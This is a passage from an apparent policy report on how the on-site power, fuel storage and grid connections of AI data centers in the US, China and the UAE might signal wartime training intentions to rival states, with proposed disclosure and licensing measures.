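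| Five Air Force bases | About 3,100 acres for AI data centers | Bids invited in October 2025 |

DOE originally wanted the first of its data centers running by the end of 2027. The Savannah River lease was still under negotiation in July 2026, so that site looks unlikely to meet the date. None of the Air Force bases seems to have a large AI data center running yet. In Executive Order 14299, Trump told the Army to start up a reactor at an American base by September 30, 2028, but the reactor does not have to serve AI.

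Savannah River would give a rival state more reason for concern than a private campus of the same size. The site handles tritium for nuclear weapons, and a weapons agency asked for a data center with dedicated generation there. But federal land also appeals to developers for commercial reasons, since it offers a large site from a single landlord that wants the project to succeed. The computers' purpose would matter more than the source of their electricity. If Amentum rented them to ordinary cloud customers, the site would differ from other American campuses mainly in its location.

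### The campus beside Pantex

Fermi America's planned campus near Amarillo, Texas, seems likely to worry a foreign analyst. Plautz (2025), in *Trump, atoms, AI and the Texas data center gusher*, describes the site as just outside the barbed-wire fence of Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The company's founders include Rick Perry, Trump's first energy secretary. They named the campus after Trump and described it as part of the effort to beat China in AI. Fermi planned up to 11 GW of generation, later raised to 17 GW, including four large reactors.

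Some of the company's official language is just as suggestive. In its reactor license application, *General and Financial Information*, Fermi America lists "defense-aligned and AI-intensive data center operations" among its specialties. It also advertises that the campus is close to a "federally hardened" site, meaning Pantex. The company plans to generate enough power on site to run the data centers and to use grid connections to help balance the supply.

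Federal officials have helped the project. According to Cleanview, Toby Neugebauer, then Fermi's chief executive, told investors that Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had personally stepped in to help the company get turbines from Siemens. An NNSA form, *Fermi America Secondary Water Main Project*, covers an easement for the company to run a 36-inch water main across Pantex land. Fermi has also sought a DOE loan.

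The location also has ordinary advantages. Decades of environmental monitoring at Pantex could shorten Fermi's permit reviews. CRN's *Fermi America Files For IPO With Big Nuclear-Powered Data Center Ambitions, Risks* reports that Fermi's stock-market filing mentioned the "normalization of nuclear activity" in the area, meaning that local people are used to it. The filing also listed an accidental explosion at Pantex as a risk. Fermi hoped to attract large AI developers and "sovereign compute platforms", according to E&E News' *Rick Perry-led company eyes DOE loan for massive AI project*. That phrase could include government customers, but there is no evidence that any have signed up.

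Fermi's record since then fits a speculative business much better than a secret government program. Its first prospective tenant withdrew in December 2025. Cleanview's satellite images from April 2026 showed no data center buildings, and that month the company lost its chief executive and finance chief. In August the cloud company TensorWave agreed to lease a 222 MW facility. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* describes the deal as binding, but the lease has since reportedly ended. Fermi's license application set a target of having the first reactor running by April 2031. In spring 2026 the NRC was still taking public comments on what its environmental review should cover, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Project Matador joins EIS pilot program; NRC seeks public input*.

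A government that needed a wartime AI site beside Pantex could have rented the computers itself and would hardly have let the project run out of customers. By then Fermi had acquired or reserved about 2 GW of gas equipment, nine times what TensorWave's facility would have needed. An analyst who compared those two figures would get an installed-to-load ratio far above the commercial range, but only because Fermi had bought turbines before it had tenants.

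Fermi's campus might in theory qualify as a defense facility under Executive Order 14299. It isn't on DOE land, so it would have to operate "in coordination with" a DOE facility, and a water-main easement is not nearly enough to meet that requirement. If DOE designated the campus anyway, or a military customer took it over, the case for the alarming reading would be much stronger.

### Why an off-grid site would stand out more in China

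China has far more electricity to spare than the United States. It added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2025 that China would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times the expected demand of the world's data centers. David Fishman, a consultant on Chinese electricity, told *Fortune* in August 2025 that the country's reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. American regions typically plan for about 15 percent. The Chinese figure probably overstates the margin by counting wind and solar plants at full output, but the difference is still very large.

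Chinese developers rarely seem to face waits for grid connections like those in Virginia or Ohio. The government has steered new data centers toward western provinces with plenty of wind, sun and coal. A remote desert campus could look to an outsider like an attempt to hide, even if the developer chose the site for its cheap power.

The main Chinese policy encouraging private power lines is a clean-energy policy. Rules from May 2025 let a wind or solar plant supply a single customer directly, with or without a grid connection. In a grid-connected project, the customer must use at least 60 percent of the power the plant could generate. That power must cover at least 30 percent of the customer's consumption, rising to 35 percent by 2030. A separate target called for new data centers in the national computing hubs to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by the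 end of 2025.

These rules could produce high installed-to-load ratios. Suppose a 1 GW data center ran at full load all year and its wind and solar plants averaged a quarter of their rated output. Meeting the 30 percent rule would take 1.2 GW of wind and solar. Matching the site's whole annual consumption would take 4 GW, plus storage for calm nights. A ratio of 4 would be odd for a gas plant but normal for a solar one.

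A site like this would also have no fuel supply for a rival to cut. If it generated only the required 30 percent of its power, it would lose the rest if the grid failed, and it could keep using its own power only if its equipment could run disconnected from the grid. A fully off-grid wind and solar site might run indefinitely, so a plant built to meet a climate rule could be harder to stop than an American gas plant.

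An off-grid gas or coal plant at a Chinese data center would be more surprising. In the earlier invented example, 30 percent of commercial sites and 90 percent of wartime sites had a gas plant, so seeing one raised the chance that a site was a wartime site from 2 percent to about 6 percent. If only 3 percent of Chinese commercial sites had a comparable off-grid plant, seeing one would raise that chance to about 38 percent.

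That calculation assumes that Chinese war planners would want on-site generation as much as American planners would, which is doubtful. The Chinese state owns the main grid companies and could keep a vital data center running by cutting power to factories. If only 15 percent of Chinese wartime sites had their own off-grid plants, seeing one would raise the chance that a site was meant for wartime use to just 9 percent. By the same reasoning, an American analyst who found no turbines at a Chinese site shouldn't be much reassured.

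Chinese companies may also leave the grid for commercial reasons. Weiqiao, a large aluminum producer in Shandong province, ran its own coal plants and power network for years because that was cheaper. Power shortages in 2021 and a drought in Sichuan in 2022 forced factories to close, so a data center owner worried about outages might want its own supply even in a country with surplus power.

No Chinese data center seems to get its power directly from a reactor. China does have at least one large underground data center, which Tencent built in tunnels inside a mountain in Guizhou province and began testing in 2018. It has room for about 300,000 servers, and Tencent has promoted both its protection and its efficient cooling. Tencent built it to store company data, years before the current race in AI training. Commercial operators elsewhere have put data centers in old mines, including one in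 Pennsylvania. A newer tunnel complex with a gigawatt of AI chips and its own fuel store would be much harder to explain as ordinary commercial storage.

### Stargate UAE

The Stargate campus near Abu Dhabi is a joint project of the UAE and the United States. G42, whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, is building it, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate the first 1 GW. When the two governments announced the campus in May 2025, the US Commerce Department said it would run on nuclear, solar and gas power.

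The nuclear power would almost certainly come from Barakah, whose output reaches the capital over the public grid. Barakah's four reactors can produce about 5.6 GW, so the finished 5 GW campus could use nearly all of it. For solar power, the state-owned developer Masdar is building 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which together should deliver a steady 1 GW from 2027. Officials have linked that project to AI, but it will supply the grid too. The published plans don't show how much of the campus's power would come from dedicated plants.

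The UAE also has less need than the United States for private plants to get around a slow grid. State companies plan the country's generation and transmission, and they can build for the campus in advance because the government wants it. A large gas plant on the campus might therefore seem more deliberate than one in Texas. But the Emirates already burn a lot of gas for power, and air conditioning creates a very high summer peak in demand, so gas turbines near a huge new customer would be unremarkable.

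A rival might attribute the campus to either the Emirati or the American government. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters reported in May 2025, American companies would get about four-fifths of the advanced chips sent to the UAE, and G42 would get the rest. The choice of power plants would mostly reflect what Emirati officials wanted, such as reliable service and a larger role in AI. It would be poor evidence of American plans, even though American companies would use most of the computing.

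The Gulf would also be a poor place for an American breakout. A government planning to finish a decisive project under attack would surely prefer Texas to a site that Iran can easily hit and has threatened to destroy.

The war has also changed what counts as suspicious in the Gulf. Armor against missiles would be hard to explain at a site in Ohio, but an owner near Abu Dhabi can point to data centers that Iranian drones have already hit.

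### What each side has said about the other's power

American officials and companies often discuss Chinese electricity, mainly as a competitive advantage. In January 2025, Burgum warned senators that the United States would lose the AI race to China without more power stations that can run at any hour. That October, OpenAI wrote to the White House about an "electron gap" with China and urged the United States to build 100 GW of new capacity a year. Neither accused China of preparing its data centers for a blockade.

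Chinese officials seem to have said almost nothing in public about why American data centers are building their own power plants. Chinese state media have mostly treated the strain on the American grid as a weakness. If officials in Beijing share that view, they may see these plants as a sign of a power shortage, which would be roughly correct.

Their private assessments could be different, and an intelligence agency that suspected a wartime purpose would have little reason to announce it. Chinese leaders can also judge by American speeches. If they rely on vivid impressions as much as the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied, a cabinet secretary comparing AI to the Manhattan Project may worry them more than even a large number of on-site gas engines.

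## Sizing and operating choices that make a site less alarming

An owner can't prove that a data center will never train through a blockade, but it can build one that would take a long time to prepare for that. A rival would want to notice the preparations and respond before they were finished, so a choice that takes years of visible construction to reverse is far more reassuring than one the owner could reverse over a weekend. The times in this table are rough estimates.

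| Choice | Cost in reliability | What a rival could conclude | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators sized to the load plus ordinary spares | None for most owners | The owner bought what any company would | Months with rented turbines, over a year with new engines |
| A grid connection that carries part of the load | A blackout slows or stops much of the site | Cutting the grid would still hurt | As long as it takes to add the missing generators |
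| A cap on stored fuel | A long fuel cutoff stops the site | Isolated training would end within days | Months for a week of fuel, about three years for 90 days |
| A plant licensed only until the grid arrives | Less backup afterward | The plant was there to save time | Days while the machines are still on site |
| An outside operator that can order the site to cut its load | Occasional forced shutdowns | The owner's own government could stop the site | At once, if that government agrees |
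| Generators without armor | Exposure to gunfire and flying debris | A strike would still work | Weeks for sandbags, years to bury the plant |

### Generators, grid connections and fuel

An owner gives up nothing by keeping a plant within the ordinary commercial range, so a rival can infer very little from that choice. The owner can also exceed that range quickly if it can find machines to rent. In a letter to Elon Musk, Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, wrote that xAI began building Colossus 1 in June 2024 and had at least 16 gas turbines by June 12. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that xAI has since bought a company that supplies mobile turbines.

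A grid connection is reassuring only if the site can't run at full load without it. Holbrook and colleagues report that Microsoft chose the location of its Fairwater data center near Atlanta for the strength of the local grid, and that the site has no on-site generation for its AI chips. Microsoft says the site can reach 99.99 percent availability for what 99.9 percent usually costs. The company made this choice to save money, but it also made the site's power supply about as unalarming to a rival as it could be.

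Few places have a grid that strong with room for another gigawatt. Elsewhere, an owner could split the load between its own plant and the grid. In Texas, a connection type called the Withdrawal-Limited Private Use Network suits this arrangement because it sets a firm limit on how much power a site may draw from the grid. A lower limit can reduce the need for new power lines, which gives the owner a commercial reason to accept it.

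A cap on stored fuel costs the owner money only when deliveries stop for longer than the stored fuel lasts. At $10 billion to $12 billion a year for a gigawatt of AI computing, each day without power after that would cost about $30 million. One such day every ten years would cost an average of $3 million a year, a tiny fraction of the site's revenue.

Air permits could serve as a model for such a cap. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year normally goes through a long federal review. According to Holbrook and colleagues, an owner can avoid the review by accepting an enforceable limit on running hours or fuel, but raising the limit later triggers the full review, as if the plant were new. Regulators also check whether they could enforce the limit. When Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico asked for a cap of 248.9 tons, the state found it too close to the 250-ton threshold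 to enforce, and the applicant lowered it to 245.

An ordinary pollution cap would still allow a long isolated run. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative emission rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 1 GW plant with a cap of 245 tons could run at full load for 93 days a year, slightly longer than a typical large training run of a few years ago. Limiting the plant to two weeks at full load would require a cap of about 37 tons. That limit would suit a plant that only backs up the grid, since an off-grid plant has to run all year. The government could waive the permit in a war, but a limit on the size of the fuel tanks would be harder to undo.

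Leaving generators without armor also costs little, because most companies wouldn't pay for armor anyway. Fences and noise walls wouldn't hurt the site's reputation. But bare generators shouldn't reassure a rival much, because armor can be added quickly. Ukraine put sandbags and stone-filled cages around many of its transformers within months.

### Whether temporary plants leave

Colossus 1 is the best evidence that bridge power can end as promised. xAI has connected the Memphis site to the grid, and Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* reports that the company removed some of its turbines. According to gentic.news, the 15 that remained have permits that expire in 2027. The grid connection made the removal possible, but lawyers for local opponents had also threatened to sue over unpermitted turbines, so the case doesn't show what an owner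 would do without legal pressure.

Across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, xAI is replacing its temporary turbines with a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant at the same site. The state let xAI run the turbines without air permits as long as each one left within 12 months, according to Scientific American. Under a later order agreed with the state, xAI must remove all 69 by July 2027. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes two of the company's three data centers as running entirely off-grid on the permanent plant, while the third draws firm power from the grid.

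A 12-month limit on each machine therefore did not limit how long the site could run alone. To reassure a rival, a license would have to cover all the generation at a site and set a date or event after which the total must fall. Even then, the government could extend the deadline in a day. The rival would be reassured mostly after the machines had left, because the owner would then have to find and reinstall hundreds of megawatts of generation.

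Plans for two newer Texas projects do not seem to include removing the generators once the grid arrives. On December 3, 2026, state regulators approved Meta's bridge plant in El Paso, which is due to start in 2027. Meta has to pay all of the plant's costs, according to *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta* (Walton, 2026). The host of a Latitude Media podcast describes a similar plan for Microsoft's Project Kilby, where 2.7 GW of generation would run off-grid for several years before connecting.

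Many of these sites may connect to the grid anyway for commercial reasons. Holbrook and colleagues know of projects that expect 99 or 99.9 percent availability on their own, and 99.9 or 99.99 percent with a grid connection. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would cut a site's time without power from about 88 hours a year to about nine. Axios describes a small off-grid data center in Virginia whose gas turbines failed for 24 hours, leaving it to run on diesel. It also describes a Stargate site in Abilene that reportedly went down for days at a time because of faulty power and cooling equipment.

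Some energy specialists think developers should connect to the grid from the start. In *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, written for the clean-energy institute RMI, Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) argue that connecting is cleaner, more affordable and fast enough. On the Latitude Media podcast, the investor Jigar Shah says that off-grid designers keep finding they need more equipment, such as spare generators, then batteries, then supercapacitors to protect the batteries. He expects owners to abandon such sites within seven years because they are too hard to run. His guest Tim Hade expects only a handful of gigawatts of off-grid sites in the next three to five years. Hade has an interest in the outcome because his company, Voltus, makes money by helping customers adjust their demand to suit the grid.

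If they are right, a rival will see more data centers join the grid even without diplomacy. But a data center that keeps its gas plant as backup can still run without the grid. The number of connected sites would then rise much faster than the number that a blackout could stop.

### Orders to cut load in Texas

Texas law lets someone other than the owner order a data center to cut its load. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, covers customers asking for a new or larger connection at a site of 75 MW or more. They must tell their utility about backup generators that can carry at least half of the site's demand. In a shortage, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can have the utility order the site to start those generators or cut its load, but only after using nearly all the services it can buy on the market. Before connecting large new customers, utilities must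 also install any equipment needed to cut them off.

Stricter terms apply when a data center wants to take power directly from a plant that already serves the public. ERCOT has 120 days to study the deal, and the state's Public Utility Commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) describes the first two approvals. In April 2026 the commission let a 265 MW data center connect to a wind farm of almost the same size in Armstrong County, and in May it approved the larger deal in Freestone County.

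In a shortage, ERCOT first warns the data center and the power plant to be ready. If conditions get worse, it orders the data center to cut its load or switch to backup, and the plant to return its output to the grid, both within 30 minutes. It then tells them when they can return to normal. ERCOT (2025) also asks each such data center how long it takes to cut its load, because it has to call the slow ones before an emergency begins.

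In July 2026, the commission ruled on the developer Crusoe's plan to add a second data center, of 260 MW, behind the same wind farm. Crusoe argued that the two sites together shouldn't have to give up about 525 MW when the wind farm could produce only 265.5 MW. The commission answered that if only the first site shut down, the second would use the wind power and none would reach the grid. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the second site must therefore disconnect completely, without payment. The conditions also bind any later owner, and the commission will review them after three to five years.

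Crusoe also warned that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated that as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when it can. A training run that saved its progress in that time would lose little work, so the main loss would be the hours the chips sat idle.

These rules keep homes supplied and let the data center keep computing on its own generators. Because they tell sites to leave the grid, they may also encourage owners to buy more generators, and more sites could then run without the grid. Construction Dive quotes Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, as saying that the July order means "this architecture now essentially requires full backup capacity". By that he meant enough to run the site off-grid for a meaningful time, though he called this an untested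 assumption.

A rule meant to reassure a rival would have to remove the backup option and require the computers themselves to shut down. The owner's side would still control the shutdown. A rival that feared loss of control of a powerful AI system might be somewhat reassured that the other government could stop it quickly, but this wouldn't help if the rival feared that government itself, which could decide not to order the shutdown.

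### How a site can avoid the rules

A fully off-grid site falls outside most of these provisions because the connection rules apply only to customers that ask for a connection. The co-location review covers only plants registered as stand-alone generators as of September 1, 2025, so a new plant built for a data center doesn't need it. The law also exempts a plant whose registration included the large customer from the start.

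Another option for a connected site is a private use network, in which one owner holds both the plant and the data center and the two count as a single customer. According to Mondaq, setting one up requires a notice to ERCOT and a check that there is only one owner, but no certificate from the commission.

Strict rules on connected sites could therefore push developers to go off-grid, the arrangement a rival would find most worrying. White & Case suggests the 30-minute shutdowns could encourage fully islanded sites and long-duration storage. The same developer is already building 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines at the wider Armstrong County site.

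Texas has also made connecting to the grid easier. In September 2026 the commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A government that wanted its data centers to stay dependent on the grid would probably do better to shorten the wait for a connection than to add conditions for developers who accept the wait. It could also apply a fuel cap through air permits or fire codes, which cover a site whether or not it has a grid connection.

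### Two designs for a 1 GW site

A commercial design that combines several of these choices differs sharply from one built for isolation. Suppose both sites have a peak load of 1,000 MW. The commercial site gets 600 MW from the grid and 400 MW from its own gas engines. It has 540 MW of engines, including ordinary spares, and enough liquefied natural gas (LNG) to generate 400 MW for two days. The isolated site has no grid connection and stores enough LNG to run the whole site for 90 days.

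| | Commercial design | Isolation design |
|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | 540 MW | 1,600 MW |
| Installed-to-load ratio | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Import capacity | 600 MW | None |
| Stored LNG | 2 million gallons | 225 million gallons |
| Endurance, in days of full-load energy | 0.8 | 90 |
| Endurance ratio with 45 days of work left | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Endurance ratio with 90 days of work left | under 0.01 | 1.0 |

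The isolated site's ratio of 1.6 would be normal for an ordinary off-grid plant in a very hot place. An analyst who counted only engines could easily miss the difference between the two, even though their fuel stores differ by a factor of more than 100.

The commercial site can lose either grid power or gas and keep some of its computers running. If the gas stops, the grid still provides 60 percent of full load. If the grid fails but gas keeps flowing, all 540 MW of engines could run, and 45 days of remaining work would take about 83 days. Some rivals would want to stop the project, but a blackout would only slow it unless they also cut the gas.

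The drawback is that 600 MW of the site would stand idle until the grid connection arrives, costing the owner $6 billion to $7 billion a year. Hardly any company would accept that just to reassure rival states. A license could instead allow the owner 1,350 MW of engines during the wait and require it to remove 810 MW once the connection was working. The owner could probably sell the removed engines, because demand for them is strong.

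Turning the commercial site into the isolated one would take about three years. The owner would need another 1,060 MW of generation, which could take up to two years to arrive, and about six LNG tanks the size of those at Sabine Pass, which could take three years to build. Filling the tanks would take roughly 22,000 truckloads, or more than seven months at 100 trucks a day, though the owner could start filling once the first tank was ready.

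An ordinary off-grid gas site, with 1,350 MW of engines and no stored fuel, would take just as long because it would need the same tanks. So for a 90-day run, limiting the engines gives a rival no extra warning.

It might give some warning of a shorter dash. A week of fuel for 1 GW is about 17.5 million gallons of LNG, enough to fill about 1,750 tanks the size of a large shipping container. The ordinary off-grid site could perhaps collect the tanks within a few months and be ready. The commercial site would also have to obtain at least 460 MW of generators, or about sixteen 30 MW turbines, which a well-connected company might rent in the same few months. A site above a gas field or a salt cavern could prepare faster, since it might not need the tanks.

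### Crime, storms and coercion

A site whose power a rival can cut off is also exposed to saboteurs, storms and criminals. Its owner would be right to ask why it should stay vulnerable to all of these threats just to reassure one foreign government. The answer depends on how long each kind of outage lasts.

Most outages caused by criminals and storms have lasted days. The Texas freeze, the Moore County shootings and the Colonial Pipeline attack each cut off power or fuel for roughly three to six days. Seven days of fuel would have carried a data center through most outages like these. A 1 GW site would need about 11 million gallons of diesel for that. Excluding tanks and generators, the fuel would cost roughly as much as the site earns in a day.

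A week of stored fuel would seldom be enough to finish a long training run. If someone cut off the site at a random moment during a 90-day run, the chance that the fuel would last until the run finished would be about 8 percent. With a 48-hour store, it would be about 2 percent. A cap of a few days to a week on stored fuel therefore leaves a rival fairly confident that a long cutoff would stop the run, while still covering most ordinary emergencies.

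The cap is much weaker against short runs. A 26-day run has about a 27 percent chance of finishing on a week of fuel, and a run of a week or less could always finish. Research with no fixed end would gain another week. If the most important training runs become short, even an ordinary emergency reserve could worry a rival.

An owner might prefer to run part of the site for longer. The fuel that runs 1,000 MW for a week would run 250 MW for four weeks, which could keep customers' services available through a long disaster. A limit on total stored energy would still work, since running fewer chips for longer doesn't increase the amount of training the site could do.

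Coercion by a state is harder to guard against. A foreign government that could black out a region for months might threaten to do so over trade or territory, even if it had no interest in AI. Only an on-site supply that lasted for months would protect the data center from that threat, and the same supply would let it train models for months. No choice of engines or fuel tanks can keep customer services running without also allowing training, because a chip that serves customers can also train a model.

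A company can keep copies of its models and essential services at other sites so that it loses less in a blackout. A government can stock spare transformers and repair the public grid faster. These steps would make a blackout less useful to a rival, but the grid operator could still cut the data center's power.

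## What outsiders can already see and what disclosure would add

An outsider can usually find out where an American data center is, which generators its owner wants to install and whether construction has started. A rival would most want to know how much fuel the site stores, but that is much harder to find out, as is whether the site could restart on its own after a blackout.

### Permits, pipelines and pictures

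Gas plant developers need air permits, and their applications often list every turbine model and its output. Locations are public too. TCEQ's summary of an application for OpenAI's Abilene campus gives the plant's latitude and longitude. For his June 2026 study, Thomas combined hundreds of permit documents, utility filings, securities filings and press releases to work out what each developer was installing. He then used high-resolution Airbus satellite images to check whether construction was under way.

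Combining satellite images with permits and other documents can show things that no single source does. In Bowling Green, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building an off-grid 350 MW gas plant for Meta. Thomas concluded that Meta will eventually connect to the grid. Satellite images showed a large substation within a few hundred feet of the site, and Meta had told local officials in a letter that it would pay for substations and transmission lines. At Meta's New Albany plants, he found no permits for batteries, but satellite images showed storage containers near the generators. Air permits need not list batteries, because batteries have no exhaust.

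Satellite images can also conflict with a developer's claims. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Fermi America's website described its Texas campus as under construction when satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months.

Thermal cameras show which machines are hot. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* includes a thermal image of a gas turbine running at Abilene in late March. The permit allows the site's ten turbines to run continuously, but the developer, Crusoe, told Floodlight that it would use them only for backup. Owners also run backup turbines to test them, so one image can't show whether Crusoe is using them for more than backup, though weekly images probably could.

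Securities filings help outsiders estimate the load. Occam Edge cites a prospectus from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in which Anthropic's fees of $1.25 billion a month cover about 325,000 chips at the two Colossus sites. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips would draw roughly 450 to 650 MW.

| Source | What it shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Generator models and allowed running hours | Batteries, the size of fuel tanks, whether the owner will build |
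| Gas contract or pipeline filing | How much gas can reach the site | Fuel in store or arriving by truck |
| Securities filing | Customers, revenue and large orders | What happens to the computers in a power failure |
| Satellite image | Engines, tanks, cooling units and construction | Underground storage and how full most tanks are |
| Thermal image | Which machines were hot at that moment | Why they were running |

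Permits can lag behind the equipment on site. At Colossus 2, eighteen rented turbines arrived before xAI had applied for a permit for the permanent plant. In Texas, small permits attract little attention because the state issues them without public notice. Floodlight found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received such permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators.

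### Stored fuel and restarting alone

The Abilene application shows that a permit can reveal a second fuel but not how long the supply would last. The owner asked to burn diesel in five 34.1 MW turbines for up to 200 hours a year each. Running all five for 200 hours would use about 2.3 to 2.7 million gallons. TCEQ's summary gives no tank size, so readers can't tell from it whether the site would store enough diesel for eight hours or eight days.

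Emergency planners often have better figures. Under a 1986 federal law, owners of hazardous chemicals must report large stocks every year to state and local planners and to the fire department. The threshold for diesel is 10,000 pounds, or about 1,400 gallons, so nearly any large data center with diesel backup would exceed it. Residents can request the reports, though owners may give quantities as ranges. Some states also withhold some reports; in 2014, the Texas attorney general's office told a state agency to do so for security reasons.

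Outsiders can sometimes learn from permit documents which generators would restart a plant, as in Shackelford County, but it takes a test to show whether the controls and breakers would work together after a total blackout. Occam Edge found no published results of such tests for any of the twelve on-site power projects it tracks. Only one project had published enough information to check how much spare capacity it had.

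### The Nexus Hubbard campus

A gas-powered campus near Hubbard, Texas, shows that an analyst who judged a site by its permit application could overstate its generating capacity sevenfold. Baxtel's *Nexus* describes a campus that will run on its own turbines, engines and batteries. The developer, Nexus Data Centers, has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generation. But Holbrook and colleagues found that the pipeline company Energy Transfer had contracted to deliver only 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of the engines that Nexus had ordered.

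Other public figures vary even more. *Nexus DC Files Application for Dallas Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026) mentions a December report of a 600 MW project, while Cleanview's tracker lists a first phase and an expansion separately.

| Public figure for Hubbard | Size |
|---|---|
| First phase in the tracker, Cleanview | 500 MW |
| Earlier reported target, Oladimeji | 600 MW |
| Engines the contracted gas could run, Holbrook and colleagues | about 750 MW |
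| Generators in the pending permit, Holbrook and colleagues | 5,230 MW |
| Expansion in the tracker, Cleanview | 7,200 MW |

The ratio of installed generating capacity to load is meaningful only when both figures come from the same stage of the project. Dividing the capacity of the permitted generators by the load of the first phase gives a ratio above 10, which would look like preparation for a siege. Dividing the 750 MW of engines by the load of the expansion gives about 0.1.

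Holbrook and colleagues think that either more gas contracts are coming or Nexus requested a large permit as a hedge before it had the gas, so the gap may shrink. S&P Global reports that the 150 million cubic feet is an initial volume, due from the end of 2026, and that the agreement includes some rights to increase it. The full permitted fleet would need about a billion cubic feet a day. An Energy Transfer subsidiary is building a 36-inch pipeline of that capacity in Louisiana and expects to take 19 months from the federal filing to first gas. Texas pipelines need fewer approvals, but a rival that watched pipeline filings would probably still get months of warning.

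State building records also suggest a modest start. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for the first building gives a cost of $400 million and a completion date of October 2027. The department lists a second building of the same size for January 2028.

The customer became clearer over a few months. In June, Thomas reported only a rumored deal with Anthropic. In August, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) described a loan for a 2,900-acre Texas campus that is probably the same one. In November, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators. If Anthropic put them all at Hubbard, they would need more than twice the gas in the initial contract.

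### What the federal surveys cover

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, publishes data on American power plants from its annual Form 860. Under EIA's instructions, the owner of a plant of 1 MW or more has to file only if the plant or its site connects to the public grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. The owner of an off-grid campus with 2 GW of engines therefore does not have to file.

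The answers also reveal little about how long a site could keep running on its own power. EIA asks owners whether they store natural gas on site and whether they can store it as a liquid, but not how much. It also asks which fuels each generator can burn, which would show whether it can run on diesel. It tells owners to leave out generators that they typically use only to restart the plant. EIA applies the same grid test to Form 923, which covers fuel use and stocks.

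In March 2026, EIA began three voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies to survey, but the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes that each had to report on only one data center. EIA's administrator wrote that the pilots would gather information about on-site generation. Kearney reports for Reuters that the early questions cover backup power and the fuel it uses.

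EIA wants to survey every American data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, starting in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. Because EIA would count data centers instead of grid-connected generators, the survey should reach off-grid sites. It isn't clear whether companies would have to answer. In 2024, EIA halted a survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued.

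A rival would learn very little about any one site even from a complete survey, because EIA plans to publish only totals. The confidentiality law EIA cites also bars it from using individual answers for anything except statistics, so the government couldn't give them to Beijing or use them to check an owner's public claims.

Two other measures leave out off-grid sites, which have no utility to report them. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its survey of electric utilities, and that federal regulators have approved a register of customers on the PJM grid that use 50 MW or more.

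### What a foreign analyst can learn about China

Commercial satellites can photograph Guizhou as easily as Texas, so an American analyst can count engines, tanks and cooling units at a Chinese site. Chinese paperwork is harder to use but still informative. Environmental regulators there publish many project reviews, along with pollution permits for thermal power plants. Reviews of data centers often list the diesel generators and the amount of diesel on site, because reviewers compare that amount with a risk threshold. A Chinese filing may therefore include more detail about stored fuel than a Texas air permit does.

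But Chinese authorities can keep sensitive projects out of the public record, and since 2023 foreigners have lost access to parts of several Chinese corporate and academic databases. Much of what is known about xAI's turbines comes from local lawsuits, legislators and reporters with thermal cameras, and Chinese sites face far less of this scrutiny. Beijing can probably learn more from public sources about American sites than Washington can about Chinese ones. If so, equal disclosure would require China to reveal more that isn't already public, which may make it harder to agree on.

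### A declaration for one site

An owner could fill most of the gaps by disclosing half a page of information. The example below uses the 1 GW commercial design described earlier, which runs on its own engines until it can take 600 MW from the grid. A rival may not trust the other country's inspectors, so the last column lists what the rival could check for itself.

| Line | Example entry | Who could check it at home | What a rival could check alone |
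|---|---|---|---|
| Peak site load | 1,000 MW | The utility and the pipeline company, from their meters | Number and size of cooling units |
| Generators on site | 1,350 MW now, 540 MW after connection | The air regulator, by reading nameplates | Number of engines and exhaust stacks |
| Import limit | None now, 600 MW after connection | The grid operator, from the connection agreement | Size of the substation and power lines |
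| Fuel storage capacity | 2 million gallons of liquefied gas | The fire marshal, by inspecting the tanks | Size of any tanks above ground |
| Expected grid date | June 2030 | The utility | Progress on the substation and lines |
| Next reactor refueling | No reactor | The nuclear regulator | Published output figures, where they exist |

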